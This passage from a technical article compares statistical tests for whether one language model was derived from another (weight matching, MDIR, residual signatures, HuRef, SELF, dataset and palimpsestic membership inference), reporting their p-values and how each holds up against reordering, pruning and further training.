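| Amber | No | 145 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 4.15 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Orca 2 | Yes | 5.73 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Code Llama | Yes | 93.3 | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Llemma | Yes | 189 | 0.01 | ε | ε |

Llemma is farther from Llama 2 than Amber is, and yet its p-value is as low as the test allows. Zhu and colleagues suggest that PermTest in effect standardises the distances, and the algebra bears this out. For the weights of any one layer,

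‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² = ‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² − 2 θ₁·θ₂

Shuffling the units changes only the last term, the overlap between the two models, because the first two terms on the right depend only on how large each model's weights are. A suspect model with large weights is far from both the real Llama 2 and every shuffled copy. The test compares these distances separately for each suspect, so it doesn't need a single threshold for all of them. For Llemma, the real Llama 2 was at a distance of 189, and all 99 shuffled copies were farther away. For Amber, about three quarters of the shuffled copies were at least as close as the real model.

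The earlier finding therefore applies to the raw distance, not to weight comparison in general. Comparing the models' outputs did no better than the raw distance. On Zhu and colleagues' measure of how far next-word probabilities diverge, Code Llama was farther from Llama 2 than the independently trained Amber was.

### Miqu

Zhu and colleagues also applied weight matching to four models with the Llama 2-70B architecture. Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, had a p-value of ε against Llama 2-70B. Two other models of the same shape served as a check. Meta's later Llama 3.1-70B had a p-value of 0.571, and Palmyra-Fin-70B, a finance model, had one of 0.539.

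The check shows that a shared architecture doesn't produce a low p-value by itself. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 2-70B even come from the same company, and the test still treated them as independent. The release dates indicate that Miqu descends from Llama 2 and not the reverse, since Meta released Llama 2 several months earlier.

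## Testing weights that were rearranged, pruned or moved into another architecture

Miqu had a tiny p-value against Llama 2 because its hidden units were still in the order set by Llama 2's initialisation. Anyone with a copied model can reorder the units without changing its outputs. The shuffling test, and the matching tests that compare a pairing of units with the original order, then stop detecting the copy.

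### Reordered copies and models of different shapes

The three-unit example from the shuffling test shows how this happens. The protected model's real order, A, B, C, scored 9.3 against the derivative, the highest of the six possible orders. Suppose the derivative's maker moves its last unit to the front. The tester gets the same six scores, but they now belong to different orders. C, A, B scores 9.3, and A, B, C scores −3.7, the lowest. The p-value rises from 1/6 to 1, although only the order of the derivative's units has changed.

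With 11,008 units, the protected model's original order is no more likely to match the suspect's new order than a random shuffle is. The p-value is then equally likely to take any of its possible values, as it would for two unrelated models. The test remains valid because its proof assumes nothing about the suspect model.

Zhu and colleagues measured this loss of power by altering the weights of Llama 2-7B and two of its derivatives, Vicuna 1.5 and Nous-Hermes, in several ways that left the outputs unchanged. They then compared each altered model with the original Llama 2. The test that matches weights gave p-values of 0.52, 0.69 and 0.77, and the test that matches activations gave 0.32, 0.86 and 0.24. Before these changes, both tests had given p-values of ε for Vicuna and Nous-Hermes.

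Two models of different shapes can't be compared weight by weight. Each MLP in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, and each MLP in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B has 8,192, so 6,144 units in each of the larger model's MLPs have no counterpart in the same position. The rows of their weight matrices also differ in length (4,096 numbers against 3,072), and cosine similarity is undefined for rows of different lengths. A tester can get around the difference in row length by comparing activations. Each unit produces one number per token, so running both models on the same text gives lists of equal length.

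### Matching the units twice

Zhu and colleagues' test does not use the original order of the hidden units. Each hidden unit of a Llama-type MLP has two rows of incoming weights, one in the gate matrix *G* and one in the up-projection matrix *U*, and the network multiplies their results. If someone moves row 17 of *G* to position 2,305, they must also move row 17 of *U* there, or the network will multiply the wrong numbers and give different answers.

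For each block, the tester

1. runs both models on the same text and records every hidden unit's gate activations (its entries of *Gx*) and up-projection activations (its entries of *Ux*);
2. pairs the units of the two models by their gate activations alone, with the same assignment algorithm as before;
3. pairs them again by their up-projection activations alone;
4. computes Spearman's correlation between the two pairings and converts it to a p-value as before.

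Fisher's method then combines the p-values from the blocks. If the models have different numbers of hidden units, the tester pads the smaller model's weights with zeros so the assignment algorithm can still run.

Suppose that someone copies a model with five hidden units and reorders them, so that units 1 to 5 of the protected model are now units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 of the copy. The correlation between this pairing and the original order is only 0.3. But matching the units by their gate activations gives the same pairing as matching them by their up-projection activations, so the correlation between those two pairings is 1. It would also be 1 for any other reordering.

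If two models are independent, no unit in one has a true counterpart in the other. The assignment algorithm still returns a best pairing for the gates and another for the up-projections, but there is no obvious reason for the two pairings to agree.

Zhu and colleagues conjecture that, in general, one can reorder the rows of *G* and preserve the outputs only by reordering the rows of *U* in the same way. They acknowledge that they cannot list every weight change that preserves a network's outputs. On the disguised copies of Llama 2, Vicuna and Nous-Hermes, the double matching gave ε each time.

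### Why the result is not an exact p-value

Shuffling the protected model made the earlier p-values exact, but it doesn't work here. A shuffle changes both pairings in the same way, so every shuffled copy has the same correlation as the original, and ranking the original among the copies can't give a p-value. The tester has to assume instead that the two pairings are unrelated when the models are independent.

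The assumption could fail if two networks trained on similar text independently develop similar units, such as ones that respond to dates. If the units resemble each other in both their gate and up-projection activations, both pairings will match them even though neither was copied from the other.

Relatively few such units would be enough to cause a false accusation. If the two pairings agreed on 2.5% of the 11,008 units (about 275) and were otherwise random, a typical block would have a p-value of about 0.004, and 32 such blocks would give a combined p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

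Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the test on the 141 independent pairs among their 21 Llama-7B models. The p-values for these pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, both for single blocks and after combining the blocks, while all the related pairs gave ε. Independent models in this collection evidently agree on far fewer than 2.5% of their units. The experiment supports the test at ordinary thresholds such as 0.01. It gives little evidence of how often independent pairs would have p-values below one in a million, because that would take far more than 141 pairs, and these all come from the same 21 models.

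They also trained two 7-billion-weight models with the same architecture (OLMo) on the same data, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the text. Independent models this similar should be the most likely to develop matching units. The double matching gave p-values of 0.809 after 100 million tokens, 0.443 after 1 billion, 0.343 after 10 billion and 0.027 after 18 billion. Four independent draws would include a value as low as 0.027 about one time in ten, so the last result does not mean the test failed. Still, the values fell at every step, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 2. The experiment is worth repeating with fully trained models before anyone relies on the test in a dispute between two developers who used the same public recipe and data.

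### Retrained layers and layers without a gate

To simulate a fairly determined adversary, Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time. They gave each replacement random initial weights and twice as many hidden units, and trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the original MLP's outputs on random inputs. They then compared the replacement with the corresponding MLP of Llama 2.

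All 32 replacements still matched. For 31 of them, the p-value was between 10⁻¹⁷⁴ and 10⁻⁶¹⁴. The weakest match was layer 31, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. Retraining had mostly failed in that layer, with a final error of 2.3, while no other layer's error was above about 0.012.

This is strong evidence of robustness, but it also means that the test responds to the function a layer computes as well as to inherited weights. None of the replacement's weights came from Llama 2, yet training it to imitate the old layer was enough to make its units match those of the old layer. A developer who trained a new model to imitate each layer's activations in another model might therefore get a tiny p-value without copying any weights. Ordinary distillation from written answers does not constrain the student's internal layers in this way.

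The same effect lets Zhu and colleagues test networks whose MLPs have no gate, such as OpenAI's GPT-2. For one MLP in each model, they train a gated substitute to reproduce its outputs on random inputs, then apply the double matching to the two substitutes. The results below use the first MLP of each model and 30,000 training steps.

| Pair | Related? | Result of the double matching |
|---|---|---|
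| GPT-2 and GPT2_PMC, fine-tuned from it | Yes | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| GPT-2 and artgpt2tox | Yes | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Yes | 1 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B | Yes | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| The original GPT and GPT-2 | No | 0.36 |
| The original GPT and DistilGPT-2 | No | 0.77 |
| The original GPT and Llama 3.2-1B | No | 0.48 |

The gap is enormous, though three independent pairs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. All three also include the original GPT.

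### Finding which layers were copied

A tester can also apply the double matching to every pair of blocks, taking one from each model. Meta reported that it had made Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B by pruning whole blocks and hidden units from Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues looked for pairs of blocks with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

All 28 blocks of the 3-billion-weight model matched blocks of Llama 3.1-8B, in the same order. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 blocks, and the four without a match were 11, 17, 23 and 29, which are six apart. There were 896 pairs of blocks to test, so a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would produce 0.09 matches on average if the two models were unrelated. In the first block, the 8,192 hidden units that Meta kept came from throughout the original 14,336, not just the first 8,192.

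The test matched only 13 of the 16 blocks in Llama 3.2-1B to a source block. It matched all 32 blocks of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, a pruned Llama 2-7B, with p-values below 10⁻⁹⁰. In a pruned Llama 3.1 from Nvidia with 16 blocks, it matched the first 15 to the same positions in the original and the last to block 32.

For models that share only some components, Zhu and colleagues compared individual weight matrices. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid that took some of its layers from Mistral-7B and replaced others. In the first block, the p-values were 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrices and 10⁻¹¹⁴ for the value matrices, but 0.52 and 0.72 for the MLP's gate and up-projection matrices. These tests use the original order, so they would fail on a reordered copy. Zhu and colleagues did not combine the p-values because they are not independent.

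### MDIR and its very small p-values

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare weights without running either model. Their method, MDIR, starts with the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole network. Reordering the MLPs' hidden units does not affect this matrix. To rearrange its columns, an adversary would have to rearrange the residual stream, which requires matching changes to almost every matrix in the model.

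Let *E* and *E*′ be the two models' embedding matrices, restricted to tokens that both vocabularies contain, and let *n* be the number of columns. MDIR first computes the rotation *Ũ* (more exactly, the orthogonal matrix, which may also include a reflection) that turns *E* as closely as possible into *E*′. For a derivative, *Ũ* should be close to no rotation at all, because fine-tuning has little reason to rotate the shared list. For a derivative with a reordered list, it should be close to a permutation matrix. MDIR finds the permutation *P* that fits best and measures the fit by the trace

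*c* = Tr(*PŨ*ᵀ)

This adds up the *n* entries of *Ũ* that *P* selects. It equals *n* for an exact copy.

To get a p-value, Zhang and Goldstein assume that if the models are unrelated, *Ũ* is equally likely to be any rotation. The trace of a uniformly random rotation has almost exactly a standard normal distribution, so for any one permutation fixed in advance, a trace of even 5 would be very unusual. The normal approximation isn't accurate enough in the far tail, so they use large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink. It gives a bound of roughly exp(−*c*²/2). MDIR picks the best of *n*! permutations, and multiplying by that number allows for the choice:

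p ≤ *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with *n* = 896, was trained further with a different vocabulary and new embeddings that started at zero. The logarithm of 896! is about 5,199, so the bound falls below 1 only when the trace exceeds about 102. After 1.6 billion tokens of training the trace was 94.5, which is not significant. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6 and the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. By the end of training, at 12 billion tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

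Zhang and Goldstein prove that *Ũ* is uniformly random when one of the two matrices consists of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, as at initialisation. Their proof doesn't cover two trained networks. It would if training treated every rotation of the shared list alike, as simple gradient descent does. AdamW, a variant of Adam widely used for language models, doesn't, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which gives individual positions in the list a special role. Zhang and Goldstein say that AdamW is harder to analyse and argue that it mostly follows the gradient anyway. Llama-type models also multiply each position by its own learned factor, which breaks the symmetry further.

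This matters less when the trace is large. A modest departure from uniformity could not plausibly raise the trace of unrelated models from around 100 to 180, so it is safe to conclude that the retrained Qwen model is a derivative. But 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ is a bound calculated under an unproven assumption, so an expert witness should not present it as the probability of a coincidence.

If the suspect's shared list is still in its original order, a tester can avoid the assumption by counting the positions that *P* matches correctly. Adam and AdamW treat all positions alike under reordering, so for independent models *P* is a random order and the earlier bound of 1/*k*! for *k* correct matches applies. At the stage when MDIR found nothing significant, 110 of the 896 positions already matched, which gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁷⁷.

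In Zhang and Goldstein's experiments, MDIR correctly classified every pair in LeaFBench, a public collection of language models with known relationships. Any threshold between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same result. PDF, the fingerprint behind the 2025 accusation against Huawei's Pangu model, was right 99.6% of the time. Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models from two random seeds on two datasets. MDIR linked the models that shared a seed and found no significant link between those that did not, even when they shared a dataset. It also found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

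MDIR can also trace individual layers, using their attention value matrices. It matched the 48 layers of SOLAR-10.7B to the first 24 and the last 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral-7B, as SOLAR's developers had reported. For Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1-8B, it identified the same 13 source blocks as the test by Zhu and colleagues, which uses different parts of the network. It also identified the three source blocks that their test had missed, which are blocks 24, 27 and 30 of Llama 3.1-8B.

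Adding random noise to the embeddings does little to hide copying from MDIR. With noise as large as the weights, the trace for a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model fell only from 1,024 to 1,022. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing. But Zhang and Goldstein warn that some combinations of changes could evade their current method, and that a non-significant result for the embeddings does not rule out copying.

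### Centered residual signatures

Another way to deal with reordering is to compare a quantity that reordering cannot change. *Training Leaves Traces* (August 2026) multiplies the two weight matrices on either side of the hidden units. For a Llama-type MLP, the product is *M* = *DU*. Reordering the units gives (*D*πᵀ)(π*U*) = *DU*, the same matrix, so there is no need to search for the right alignment. Rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights by some factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, cancels in the same way.

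The products of unrelated models are slightly similar, because training gives all of them a component along the identity matrix *I*. The method therefore subtracts that component:

*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) × *I*

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *d* is the length of the shared list. The centered residual signature of a block is *R* scaled to unit length. The lineage score of two models is the average cosine similarity of their signatures over matching blocks, so it is 1 for an exact copy and about 0 for unrelated models. Among small GPT-2 models trained independently, subtracting the identity component cut the average similarity from 0.027 to 0.0015.

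Shuffling the hidden units of derivatives of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 removed nearly all of the raw weight similarity but changed the lineage score by less than 10⁻⁷. On a benchmark of small networks, the average scores of related and unrelated pairs were 76 standard deviations apart for raw weight similarity and 53 for the signature. After reordering, the gap fell to 2 for raw weight similarity and stayed at 53 for the signature. Rescaling made no difference to the signature either, but it was tested only on the small networks because it would have changed the outputs of the GPT-2 models.

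The signature also survives common modifications. In GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, the average score was 0.999 after quantisation (storing the weights with less precision) and 0.98 after further training. It stayed at or above 0.855 after pruning deleted up to 70% of the weights. No unrelated or distilled model scored above 0.004. When the researchers averaged the weights of two small networks, or copied some blocks from one into the other, the score rose with the share that came from the protected model.

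Long further training lowers the score much more. Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 0.995 against the base model, but Code Llama scored 0.336. The paper's text reports absolute scores below 0.00005 for seven independent models with the same architecture, but its table lists one of them, OpenLLaMA, at 0.0004. Code Llama's score is more than 800 times even that larger figure.

The paper calculates its p-value by ranking the suspect among independent models, so with seven of them the p-value cannot be lower than 1/8 (0.125), however large the gap. A tester could lower this limit by using the lineage score as the statistic in the shuffling test. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues allows any statistic, and reordering the protected model's shared list changes its signatures. With 999 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.001. The p-value would be exact under the usual conditions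 on the protected model's training, and reordering the suspect's hidden units would not change it.

The method requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same *d*, so it cannot compare Llama 3.1-8B with its pruned descendants. In a small network, an attack designed to lower the score reduced it to the level of unrelated models while raising the network's error by only 1.5%. Rotating the shared list would also destroy the signature. Zhu and colleagues prove that adjustments elsewhere in a Llama-type model can keep its outputs the same after such a rotation, although *Training Leaves Traces* argues that the learned factor at each position would make them change. Zhu and colleagues' disguised copies of Llama 2 would be a good test for the signature.

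### HuRef, SELF and singular values

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published before these methods, also multiplies matrices so that rearrangements cancel. One of its products combines the embedding matrix with the attention query and key matrices, and has one row and one column for each token. Changing the order of the shared list or the order inside the attention matrices doesn't affect it. HuRef then measures how similar two models' products are.

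Zhu and colleagues found HuRef similarities of at least 0.988 between Llama 2 and its derivatives Vicuna and Nous-Hermes. After they disguised the derivatives, partly with a change that HuRef's designers had not allowed for, the similarities fell to between 0.03 and 0.16, while independent models scored up to 0.13. Further training also lowers HuRef's score, which was 0.999 for a Llama 2 derivative trained on 1.8 billion more tokens, 0.50 after 13 billion, and 0.23 for Llemma. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) quotes these figures from earlier work by the developers of a rival method.

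They also demonstrate an attack by a dishonest accuser. HuRef computes its products for a sample of input tokens, and the accuser can choose tokens that make unrelated models look similar. An accused developer should therefore ask for the inputs to be fixed in advance or chosen by a neutral party. The same precaution makes sense for the double matching, which also depends on the chosen text and has not been proven safe for every choice.

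SELF needs no inputs. It compares singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space. These values do not change when someone reorders the shared list or applies compensating changes inside the attention layers. Zhang and colleagues calculate 256 singular values and 256 eigenvalues from the query and key matrices in each of the first eight layers, scale them, and add up the differences between the two models. They classify one model as derived from the other if the total is below 24.

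Reordering OPT-1.3B changed its SELF fingerprint by 0.005, and altering the attention layers internally changed it by at most 0.026. Llama 2's chat model was at a distance of 0.8 from the base model, and Llemma was at 12.7. Ten unrelated models were all at least 34 from the two protected models. The threshold leaves little margin for heavily pruned models, since a 1.3-billion-weight model pruned from Llama 2 was at 23.3, just inside it. SELF also gives no p-value for how likely a distance of 23 is to arise by chance.

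Simpler signatures that use only the singular values of individual weight matrices are much less reliable. In *Training Leaves Traces*, comparing these signatures separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly on small networks, but on GPT-2 models it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison failed completely after rescaling, because rescaling changes singular values, though reordering does not.

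### Results by type of modification

The table lists the published results. "No result" means the method's developers did not report a separate experiment for that modification. Scores from different methods are not comparable because some are p-values, some are similarities, and SELF's are distances.

| Method | Reordering | Rescaling | Pruning | Merging | Quantisation | Long further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
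| Shuffling test and matching against the original order | No power | No result | Cannot compare different shapes | No result | No result | 0.01 (shuffling) and ε (matching) for Llemma |
| Double matching | ε for disguised copies | ε for disguised copies | Finds the source blocks of pruned Llama models | No result | No result | ε for Llemma |
| MDIR | Proved unaffected by reordering of the shared list | Proved unaffected by uniform scaling of the embeddings | 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama 3.2-1B | No result | No result | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ after 12 billion tokens with a new vocabulary |
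| Centered residual signatures | Score changes by less than 10⁻⁷ | No change on small networks | 0.855 or more with up to 70% of weights deleted; needs the same shape | Score follows the share inherited | 0.999 | 0.336 for Code Llama |
| HuRef | Unaffected by reordering alone, but fails on disguised copies | Unaffected inside the attention layers, but fails on disguised copies | 0.35 to 0.61 for models with fewer units | No result | No result | 0.23 for Llemma |
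| SELF (threshold 24) | Distance of 0.005 | 0.026 or less inside the attention layers | 9.8 to 23.3 for models with fewer units | No result | 0.02 or less | 12.7 for Llemma |

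## Testing a model through queries with the owner's training records

When a company keeps a suspect model's weights on its own servers, the protected model's owner can still use a record of which texts the protected model was trained on, and in what order. Networks respond slightly differently to their training material than to new material, and a model derived from the protected one inherits some of this difference.

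### Dataset inference

In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) built a hypothesis test for detecting stolen image classifiers. They reasoned that every stolen copy carries information from the owner's private training set, whether the thief took the weights, distilled the model or stole the data itself. Training tends to move a classifier's decision boundaries, where its answer switches from "cat" to "dog" for example, away from its training images. It should therefore take more random noise to change the classifier's answer on a training image than on a new one.

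To use this, the tester

1. adds noise to an image in a random direction, step by step, until the label changes, and repeats this to get 30 distances per image;
2. trains a small network on the protected model's distances to tell private training images from public ones;
3. applies that network to the suspect model's distances for a few private and public images, and compares the average scores of the two groups with a t-test.

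A small p-value leads to the verdict "stolen", and any other result is inconclusive. With ten private images from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy, about 10⁻⁴ for a model trained only on labels supplied by the protected model, and 0.675 for an independent model. Unlike the tests on weights, dataset inference could therefore catch some distillation. But on CIFAR100, which has 100 categories, the p-value for models trained on the protected model's answers was about 0.1.

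The independent model in this experiment was unusually easy to clear because its training data were the same public images that the small network had learned to label as public. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, made a fairer comparison. They split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves and trained the owner's model on one and an unrelated developer's model on the other. Although the models shared no training images, the test gave the unrelated model a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR100 the p-value was about 10⁻². Revealing more private images strengthened the false accusation. *MOVE* (2022) reports a similar experiment with disjoint halves, in which dataset inference was wrong in every case.

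The error is in the t-test's null hypothesis, which assumes that an innocent model treats the private and public images alike. An innocent model may not, because two developers who work on the same problem with similar data end up with similar decision boundaries, and the small network has learned to recognise boundaries of that kind.

Szyller and colleagues also found a way to evade the test. They trained a model on the owner's stolen data but altered the images at each step to provoke mistakes, which makes a classifier more resistant to noise on all inputs. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR10 and 0.43 on CIFAR100, while accuracy fell by 6 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

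A language model's owner can avoid false accusations by setting aside a random part of the collected texts before training. The owner later compares the probabilities that a suspect model assigns to these texts with those it assigns to the training texts. An independent model is equally likely to favour either group, so the owner can get an exact p-value by shuffling the group labels.

Comparing a model's responses to training texts and held-out texts works only while the held-out texts stay secret. Someone who has them can train a copy on them too, which removes the difference between the two groups. Each test also sends some of the texts to the suspect model's operator, who can keep them. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, add that a held-out set large enough to publish would have to be about the size of the training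 set, so the owner would have to plan for it and give up a great deal of training data. Their own test needs no held-out set because it uses the order of the training texts.

### Why recent texts leave a stronger trace

Each training step raises the probability that a language model assigns to the texts in that step's batch, and later steps partly undo the change. Potts (2026), who co-authored the test, illustrates this in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also publish its training data. The measure is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss means the model predicted the text better. After a single exposure to a new text, the model's loss on it fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose slowly but was still between 2.50 and 2.55 after 200 steps.

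A finished model has therefore forgotten its early texts more than its recent ones. Potts shows this pattern by measuring the loss of a model, saved at intervals during training, on texts from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the texts from step 75,000 and higher the earlier the texts had appeared. It was highest on the texts from step 100,000, which the model had not yet processed. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such separation. The word "palimpsestic" in the paper's title refers to parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under newer writing.

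*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, concludes that work with better methods has confirmed that models memorise recent data more. Potts recalls that the developers of Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, had earlier found that the texts their models could recite were spread evenly over the training run. Potts's explanation is that word-for-word recitation is too strict a test to detect small shifts in probability.

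### The statistic and its size

The owner's record consists of texts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and the training steps *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ at which the protected model processed them. The tester obtains the suspect model's probability for each text and computes

*r* = Spearman's correlation between log P(*x*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ

The correlation *r* should be positive for a derivative, because it assigns higher probabilities to the later texts, and close to zero for an independent model. The p-value calculation is the same as for matched hidden units, and for correlations this small the test statistic simplifies to *t* ≈ *r*√*n*.

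Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations of only 0.001 to 0.1, even when the suspect was the protected model itself. But *t* grows with the number of texts. With *r* = 0.01 and 10,000 texts, *t* is about 1 and the p-value is 0.16, which is weak evidence. With a million texts, *t* is about 10 and the p-value is about 10⁻²³. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ needs a *t* of about 5.6, which takes about 315,000 texts when the correlation is 0.01 and over 31 million when it is 0.001.

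### Why shuffling makes the p-value valid

Suppose the training data contain encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and an independent suspect model assigns much higher probability to the encyclopedia articles. If the owner shuffled the data, the articles were as likely to come early as late. This difference adds noise to the correlation but cannot raise it on average. The same is true of any other property of the texts, including whether the suspect's developer trained on them too.

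Kuditipudi and colleagues formally define a training record as shuffled if reassigning its steps among the texts, by any permutation, leaves its probability distribution unchanged. The tester ranks the real record's score among the scores of reshuffled records, and the p-value is exact for the same reason as in the shuffling test for hidden units. The proof also requires no assumptions about how the developer trained the suspect model.

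The tester can use a permutation test instead of relying on the *t*-distribution, because the suspect model scores each text only once and reshuffling the step numbers takes almost no compute.

The test requires the protected model to have trained on its texts in random order. If it trained on textbooks first and web pages afterwards, any independent model that handles web pages better would show a positive correlation with that order. Many developers train in such phases. The owner can still run the test within one phase if the texts in that phase were in random order.

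Kuditipudi and colleagues assign a text that occurs several times to the last step at which it appears. Frequently repeated texts therefore tend to have late step numbers, and any model trained on similar data will also predict them better, so even an independent model could show a faint upward trend. Removing the repeats, or choosing one appearance at random, avoids the problem. There is no sign of it in the published results, which include about 75 comparisons of a model with the training order of a model it does not descend from. Two of these gave p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about four. One of the models was a rerun of a Pythia model with a different random seed, and its p-value against the original order was 0.54.

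The test can also give a small p-value without any copying if two developers use the same shuffled files. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family in which models of every size trained on the same data in the same order. The test links all of them to that order, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³ for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights and 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for one with 12 billion, though neither was derived from the other. EleutherAI also distributes the data already shuffled, so another developer could train a model from scratch on the same sequence of texts. To prove copying, an owner has to show that the other developer could not have obtained the order another way.

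### Subtracting a reference model

Most of the variation in a text's probability has nothing to do with when a model processed it. A legal boilerplate paragraph is easy to predict, and a list of serial numbers isn't. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise with a reference model, one known to be independent of the protected model's training order:

*r* = Spearman's correlation between log(P(*x*ᵢ) / P₀(*x*ᵢ)) and *t*ᵢ

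where P₀ is the reference model's probability. The ratio shows how much more predictable the suspect finds a text than an ordinary model does.

The choice of reference model makes a large difference. In the results below, the suspect is the protected model itself, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. EleutherAI trained it on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a public text collection, and trained the Pythia reference models on the standard Pile.

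| Reference model | p-value with 4 million tokens | p-value with 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.21 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.90 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.16 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ |

The best reference model is about as capable as the protected model and was trained on almost the same texts in a different order. Pythia includes such models. Most owners would have to train one, or use someone else's model and make many more queries.

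If the reference model secretly descended from the protected model, the test would miss true derivatives but would not cause false accusations. The reference model's own probabilities would rise with the training step, and subtracting them would push the correlation down.

### Results on 41 derivatives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 public models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo. The models' developers had fine-tuned them on example conversations or on people's preferences between answers, and in some cases had averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models. The tests used 100,000 texts of 64 tokens for Pythia, a million for most of the OLMo models, and five million for one OLMo version.

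The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 34 of the 41. The paper's abstract mentions six exceptions, but its tables list seven, four from Pythia and three from OLMo. The three OLMo exceptions still had p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two of them belong to the version for which the researchers had the order of the training data for only the first epoch, or pass through the data.

The four Pythia exceptions all have about 1.4 billion weights, the smallest size tested. One had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the test effectively missed the other three, which had p-values of 0.027, 0.33 and 0.64. On text like the original training data, those three had losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their parent models, so they typically gave the correct next token roughly between a quarter and a thirteenth of the probability their parents did.

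Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the changes that let these models escape detection also greatly lowered their quality. That is probably right for general use, but the loss measures how well a model predicts web text, and a developer who wants only a narrow assistant might not mind a model that does this poorly. One of the three is a finance model, and nobody measured whether it performs worse than its parent on financial tasks.

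The test has much less power against distillation. Potts reports pilot experiments that found a signal only when the student had learned from an enormous number of the teacher's outputs, possibly as many texts as the teacher had trained on. A faint trace of the training order can evidently pass through the teacher's outputs, but an owner could not use it in practice.

### Training for more than one epoch

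Developers often pass through their data more than once and reshuffle it each time, but the order of the first epoch still leaves a detectable trace. The original OLMo model with 7 billion weights trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the final model against the first epoch's order and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, using 64 million tokens of queries. For a later version that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, they needed 256 million tokens of queries to get below 10⁻⁴.

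A more extreme test used a tiny model of 3 million weights, trained for ten epochs on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The final model's probabilities generally showed the order of the last four or five epochs, but did not reliably show the order of the earlier ones.

If a model was trained for several epochs, the tester should check each epoch's order separately as well as the whole record. One Pythia derivative with 6.9 billion weights had a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹²⁹ against the first epoch and 0.58 against the second. Testing three orders makes a false positive more likely, so Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend multiplying the smallest p-value by three.

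Continued training on new batches does not quickly remove the trace either. One experiment treated the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model at step 70,000 as the protected model and the same run at step 140,000 as its derivative. Although half of the derivative's training came after the copying, the p-value was still about 10⁻⁶⁶ from only 40,000 texts.

### Services that return no probabilities

Many online services return only text. The tester can send such a service the opening of a training text several times and count how often it continues with the correct next token. If it does so in 12 of 16 attempts, the estimated probability of that token is 0.75. A single attempt gives an estimate of 0 or 1, so the tester learns very little about one text, but single attempts on millions of texts are still informative.

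Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated such a service with the 7-billion-weight OLMo model and three million training texts, using the first 16 tokens of each as the prompt.

| Attempts per text | Correlation of the estimates with the true probabilities | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 0.92 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Sixteen attempts per text did no better than four, so beyond a few attempts, the number of texts limits the test more than the precision of each estimate. A tester with a fixed budget should probably send more texts rather than repeat the same ones.

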